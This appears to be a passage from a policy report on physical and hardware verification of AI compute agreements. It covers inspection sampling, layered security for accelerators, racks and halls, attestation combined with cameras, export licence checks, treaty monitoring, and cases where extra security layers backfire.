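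*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) estimates that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures, based on two and a half years of error records from Delta, a supercomputer with several types of NVIDIA GPU. However, the estimate concerns the availability of machines that can return to service after a crash, unlike a dead accelerator in a sealed rack.

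The same study found that the GPU System Processor was the GPU hardware component most vulnerable to failure. It is one of the control processors that could run governance logic after a firmware update, so a common hardware fault could stop an accelerator from answering the verifier, which might look like tampering.

Spares also work better in an NVL72 than in Google's TPU grids. In an NVL72, the switches still connect the remaining accelerators after one fails, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect a single failed chip in a TPU grid to cause significant routing problems. *ReviveMoE* argues that high failure rates call for recovery methods that don't depend on the hardware returning quickly, and a sealed unit would need such methods in its software.

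### Inspecting a sample

The size of the units also affects how likely random inspections are to find tampering. Suppose the operator has altered 10% of the units and inspectors check 5%. With sealed racks, they would check five of 100 and have a 42% chance of finding an altered one. With sealed packages, they would check 360 of 7,200 and be almost certain to find one.

The difference comes from the number of checks rather than the percentage. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check 25 racks or 29 packages. But 25 racks contain 1,800 accelerators, so examining their contents would take far longer than examining 29 packages.

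Larger units also let an operator concentrate its cheating in fewer places. An operator that needs only 72 accelerators could alter a single rack, and inspectors checking five racks would have a 5% chance of choosing it. If the operator had to alter 72 separate packages, inspectors checking 360 packages would have about a 97.5% chance of finding at least one.

Reaching a package is slow because someone has to switch off a tray, pull it out and open it. If this takes an hour, checking 360 packages chosen at random would take about 334 hours, since they would be spread over about 334 trays. Inspectors could instead check all four packages in each of 90 randomly chosen trays, which would take 90 hours. They would still have more than a 99.99% chance of finding an altered package, even if the operator had concentrated the 720 altered packages in 180 trays. Opening all 27 trays in each of five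 racks would take 135 hours and give only a 42% chance. Checking only the seals on the rack doors would be much quicker, but the inspectors would have to trust those seals.

If a check recognises an altered unit only half the time and the results are independent, the chance that checking five racks finds an altered one falls from 42% to 23%, while checking 360 packages is still almost certain to find one. But the results may not be independent, because an operator that can reproduce a seal perfectly can probably do it 720 times, in which case 360 checks are no more likely to find tampering than one.

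Inspectors could supplement external checks by taking a few packages apart to look for damage those checks would miss, since nobody knows how to fully inspect a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Destroying 29 packages would use up 0.4% of the cluster and give a 95% chance that the sample includes an altered one.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of untouched packages, checking 360 untouched packages would produce three or four false alarms. The agreed procedure for anomalies would therefore have to include a second test.

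Inspectors can't sample halls when there is only one, but they could sample its repairs. If a tenth of the 360 yearly accelerator repairs concealed tampering, reviewing the footage of 28 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one case of tampering. Noticing it would depend on the camera having a clear view of the technician's hands.

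## Combining boundaries

A package protects its keys well but has no way to signal that an attack is under way. A hall has cameras and guards, but one breach can expose every accelerator inside. The obvious answer is layering, which means protecting the same rule with several boundaries or checks, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others.

### When a second layer helps

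A second layer adds security only if it fails for different reasons from the first and keeps working after someone has breached the first. The chance that both layers miss an attempt is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an attempt the first has missed.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attempts:

| How the failures are related | Attempts that both layers miss |
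|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% |
| Half of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as one bribed guard | 5.3% |
| The layers share nothing, but both struggle against skilled attackers | 6.8% |
| All the misses have a shared cause, such as one stolen key | 10% |

The third row assumes that skilled attackers make a tenth of the attempts, and that each layer misses 82% of their attempts and 2% of the rest. This could happen even if a verifier bought the layers from different suppliers and gave them different keys.

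Adding layers doesn't solve the problem of failures with a shared cause. A third layer cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if the failures are unrelated, but only from 5.3% to 5.0% if the same bribed guard covers all three layers.

Some shared causes of failure are hard to spot. For example, an enclosure based on a physically unclonable function could encrypt the firmware that its accelerator needs, so that breaking in would leave the accelerator unusable. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained this firmware once could unlock every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Thousands of separate enclosures would then fail together. ASIS International's *Lessons for Layering* (2010), by Roger Johnston of Argonne National Laboratory, gives a simpler example, in which a new layer runs on the same power source as the older one it is meant to back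 up.

An attacker may also be able to stop a layer's warnings from getting through without breaching the layer, for example by blocking a rack sensor's messages on the network. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any accelerator that stops sending it, so that cutting the cable would itself raise an alarm.

### A task for each boundary

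The five boundaries are good at different things, so each can have its own task:

| Boundary | Main task | What can still work after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Hold the keys and stop the chip | The hall can notice that someone removed the chip |
| Board or server | Protect measurements, clocks and the host's memory | The package can still refuse to run without a licence |
| Rack | Contain the fast links | Encryption can still hide the data on those links |
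| Hall | Keep tools away and buy time for detection | Every smaller boundary is still closed |

Petrie and Aarne think a larger enclosure may be important even when the chip has its own, because the outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools to the inner one. Altering a die takes laboratory equipment that would be hard to set up unnoticed beside a rack, so an operator would probably have to take the accelerator to a laboratory. The hall's sensors would then need to detect a missing accelerator, which is much easier than detecting a tiny hole.

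The inner boundary helps the outer one too. In the earlier example, the verifier had a 92% chance of catching an operator who took 1,000 accelerators from a hall, four at a time. Suppose the accelerators also check for a licence, and the operator ruins half of them while trying to disable the check. To end up with 1,000 usable accelerators, the operator would have to take 2,000 over 500 trips, and the chance of detection would rise to 99.3%.

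Delaying an attacker is useful only if the inner boundary holds until someone responds. The SL5 draft takes its alarm rules from US intelligence facilities and requires a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. But the guards who respond work for the operator. If the operator is the suspect and an inspector needs two days to arrive, the package has to hold for two days or respond by itself, for example by wiping its keys.

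### Protected chips inside a guarded hall

The SL5 draft requires protection for the chips as well as the secure rooms that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the computing cores, memory and root of trust. The accelerators would encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink. They would also confirm each other's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

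Combining walls with encryption is sensible because they fail for different reasons. A disloyal technician who is cleared to enter can reach a cable but will find only ciphertext on it. An attacker who finds a flaw in the encryption still needs access to the cable to exploit it.

The draft applies the same reasoning between buildings. Every connection between facilities needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Cables from the most sensitive machines also need physical protection, such as hardened or alarmed conduit, once they leave the secured area. The usual US rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too.

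Layers in series make a system less reliable, however. If two encryptors each block traffic when they fail, and each is out of order 0.1% of the time, the connection will be down about 0.2% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups.

A bigger problem is that suitable accelerators may not exist in time. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because it depends on the CPU and has a limited threat model. Since the missing features take years to develop, they urge AI companies to get involved while chipmakers are still planning their designs. A company that built an SL5 hall today could encrypt some of its NVLink traffic but would rely mostly on the walls to stop physical attacks.

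A verifier who suspected the company would also need to change who approves the software. In the draft, accelerators run only signed code, but the company decides what to sign. Requiring the verifier's signature as well would prevent the company from approving a forbidden workload by itself.

The full combination is easiest to justify for protecting model weights, because one leak is enough to lose them. Enforcing a limit on large training runs requires less protection. Someone who taps an NVLink cable inside a sealed rack may learn secrets but gains no computing power, so the operator could leave those links unencrypted and avoid slowing training by 10% or more.

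### Attestation joined to cameras

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's layers of protection are working. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes letting them check. Processors and network chips can already attest to their identity and firmware, but these tools are fragmented. Aarne would extend them to the whole data center and combine them with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, and with access controls whose records those parties could verify.

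Attestation and cameras each provide evidence the other can't, since a signed report identifies the firmware and a camera can show an open server. The records are more useful when the verifier compares them. Suppose four accelerators in one tray stop responding at 2:05 pm and return at 3:10 pm. If the door log shows a technician entering at 1:50 pm, the camera shows that person replacing a drive in the same tray, and the accelerators return with the same identities, the event was probably a repair. If nobody entered the room, the verifier should investigate. To fake a repair, the operator would have to make all three records agree, including their timing.

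The cameras, doors and accelerators should each sign their own records, because anyone who controlled a single server that signed them all could produce a consistent set of false records.

Aarne argues that companies have commercial reasons to adopt such a system. It could increase customers' trust, make deployments abroad more secure and let AI companies prove "moment to moment" that they meet security requirements. This makes it more likely that someone will pay for it before a treaty exists. However, Aarne gives no detailed design in the short talk and acknowledges that both the research and the standards are unfinished. Governments can't require or negotiate over such a system until someone specifies exactly what it has to prove.

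### Exported chips in a commercial cloud

Suppose the US government lets a foreign cloud company buy 10,000 accelerators. The company wants to keep its customers and its supply of chips, so the main danger is that some accelerators disappear unnoticed. The regulator trusts the chipmaker, and the protection has to keep working after a chip leaves the building.

The best combination here is a licence check in the package, a location check before each licence renewal and occasional surprise counts of the chips. The racks and halls would need only ordinary commercial security, since sealing them would make repairs harder and would not prevent the use of a chip that had already been removed.

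The counts are necessary because the other two layers both rely on the chipmaker's hardware and firmware, so one flaw could defeat them together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking each chip's unique identifier and counting the chips to make sure none are missing. If 100 were missing, a random check of 300 would probably detect it, as with altered accelerators. The inspectors should read the identifiers from the hardware itself, because a report over the network would rely on the same firmware as the location check.

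This combination is fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed for location checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The accelerators would cost $300 million, at about $30,000 each. Ansari rates software-based location checks as a near-term option but thinks hardware-enforced licences still need research, so a regulator could start with location checks and counts.

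The cloud company's government may object more strongly than the company does. Ansari notes that the power to disable chips remotely gives its holder geopolitical leverage. A 90-day licence would give the cloud company time to resolve a dispute or a technical failure, but it would give a smuggler just as much time.

The cloud company would also have to verify its customers' identities to show who is renting the accelerators. Ansari considers this straightforward for one company but harder across several, because a customer that one provider rejects can split the work among others.

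### A treaty between rival states

In a treaty, neither state can rely on the other's chips or guards, so the combination should start with a hall that both sides monitor. Inside it, they would seal each group of accelerators that shares a fast network and put gateways on the connections that leave the group. The packages' own protection would help, but the treaty shouldn't depend on it.

To keep the layers independent, each state could supply one of two gateways in series. Each gateway would keep its own record, so anyone giving a false account would have to fool both. The states could divide the cameras and door sensors in the same way. Each state would have to let the other inspect its equipment for hidden spying functions, which would be slow and expensive.

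Even perfect monitoring of one hall doesn't reveal a second, undeclared hall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into subgoals, such as confirming what declared computers did and ruling out hidden ones. It argues that a system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the easiest route.

Suppose the known halls have three independent layers that each miss 10% of violations, so only 0.1% get past all three. If the verifier would miss a hidden hall 40% of the time, the state will build a hidden hall. Adding a fourth layer to the known halls would not help the verifier find it, so the money would be better spent on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

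*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes three further layers: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These could reveal a hidden hall, and would make the physical boundaries harder to defeat because a state needs people to find flaws and alter hardware. If a secret project had 50 members and each had an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 64%. A state could lower that chance by using a small, closely watched team, and small teams become more capable as AI automates more of the work.

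Stopping a state that left the treaty would require an off-switch in every package that shut down the chips unless both sides approved. However, Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote control as a threat to their sovereignty, and a nuclear-armed rival would be at least as reluctant. The realistic aim is to ensure that the other side finds out quickly when a state leaves.

### Chips already installed

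Millions of accelerators already in use lack the protection that these proposals call for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For these chips, the verifier has to start with the outer boundaries and work inward.

The combination would be a monitored hall, tamper-evident seals on the servers or racks, and separate devices that measure power and sample network traffic. It wouldn't rely on the packages to enforce anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it may be easy to confirm that a data center is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm that it can protect model weights.

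Counting chips and measuring power work well together. The same paper proposes comparing a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. If the operator hid 1,000 extra accelerators behind a wall, inspectors might not find them, but the accelerators would still use electricity. If the operator replaced some accelerators with a different model that used the same amount of power, the meter reading would stay the same, but checking the identifiers could reveal the change.

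*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier might need only one device per rack, rather than one per chip, if the parties accept larger errors. For 100,000 accelerators in racks of 32, that would mean 3,125 devices instead of 100,000. According to the paper, outside measurements will probably be most useful in the early years of an agreement. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will take less computing power, so a small error in the accounts could hide a serious violation.

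All these layers depend on the operator's permission, so they share a cause of failure. The parties should therefore require protected packages in new accelerators, so that this dependence shrinks as old accelerators wear out.

### Costs and false alarms

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a 20% increase in costs with high-level support. Encrypting NVLink during training could use up much of that 20%, before any spending on enclosures or inspectors. The full SL5 combination is therefore realistic only for a few very sensitive systems.

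Improving an existing layer can also be better value than adding one. Suppose a layer misses 10% of attempts, and there is enough money either to cut that to 5% or to add a second layer. If the second layer would catch 60% of what the first misses, the two together would miss 4%, so adding it is better. If it would catch only 20%, they would miss 8%, so improving the first layer is better. A verifier should ask the supplier how the new layer performs on attempts that existing layers miss, since its overall success rate could be misleading.

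False alarms add up too. If two layers each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is about 2%. Acting only when both layers raise an alarm would cut this to 0.01%. But if each layer misses 10% of attempts, 19% would then go undetected.

A better solution is to match the response to the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a temporary pause in the use of the computers. For example, someone could review the camera footage after one alarm, and an inspector could visit after two.

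### Extra layers that make security worse

Every new device is another thing to trust. ASIS International describes a company that tried to improve security by storing a door key in a new cabinet instead of having the guard on duty carry it. The cabinet was easy to force open and also held keys to other sensitive areas, so adding it weakened the existing protection.

Designers can test whether a new layer weakens the others by assuming that an attacker has complete control of it. If the other layers would then be weaker than they would be without it, the new layer needs a different design. A gateway that handles only encrypted data passes this test for secrecy, but one that holds every accelerator's decryption key fails it.

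People may also take less care when they think another layer will protect them. ASIS International gives the example of a trucking company that started tracking its shipments by GPS. Drivers paid less attention to their trucks, and one left the cab unlocked with the keys inside. In *Security in Depth*, Johnston (2009) describes showing managers a simple, successful attack and an inexpensive way to counter it. On at least two dozen occasions, including at nuclear facilities, the manager replied that there were other layers.

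The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are supposed to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a simulation to test Sagan's three explanations: shared failures, guards leaving the work to one another, and people taking more risks because they feel protected. The simulation supported two of the three, including shared failures. Anecdotes and a simple simulation can't show how often extra layers do harm, but they give verifiers a good reason to test each layer as if it were the only one.

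Inspectors could do this by staging breaches and recording which layers detected them. If a layer detected all 29 staged breaches, the verifier could be about 95% confident that it missed no more than 10% of attempts of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that two layers together missed no more than 1% would take 299 breaches, with none missed by both layers. Testing the layers separately takes far fewer breaches, but multiplying their miss rates is valid only if their failures are unrelated. Some tests should therefore target likely shared causes of failure, for example by cutting the power to both layers or having the guard on duty cooperate with the intruder.
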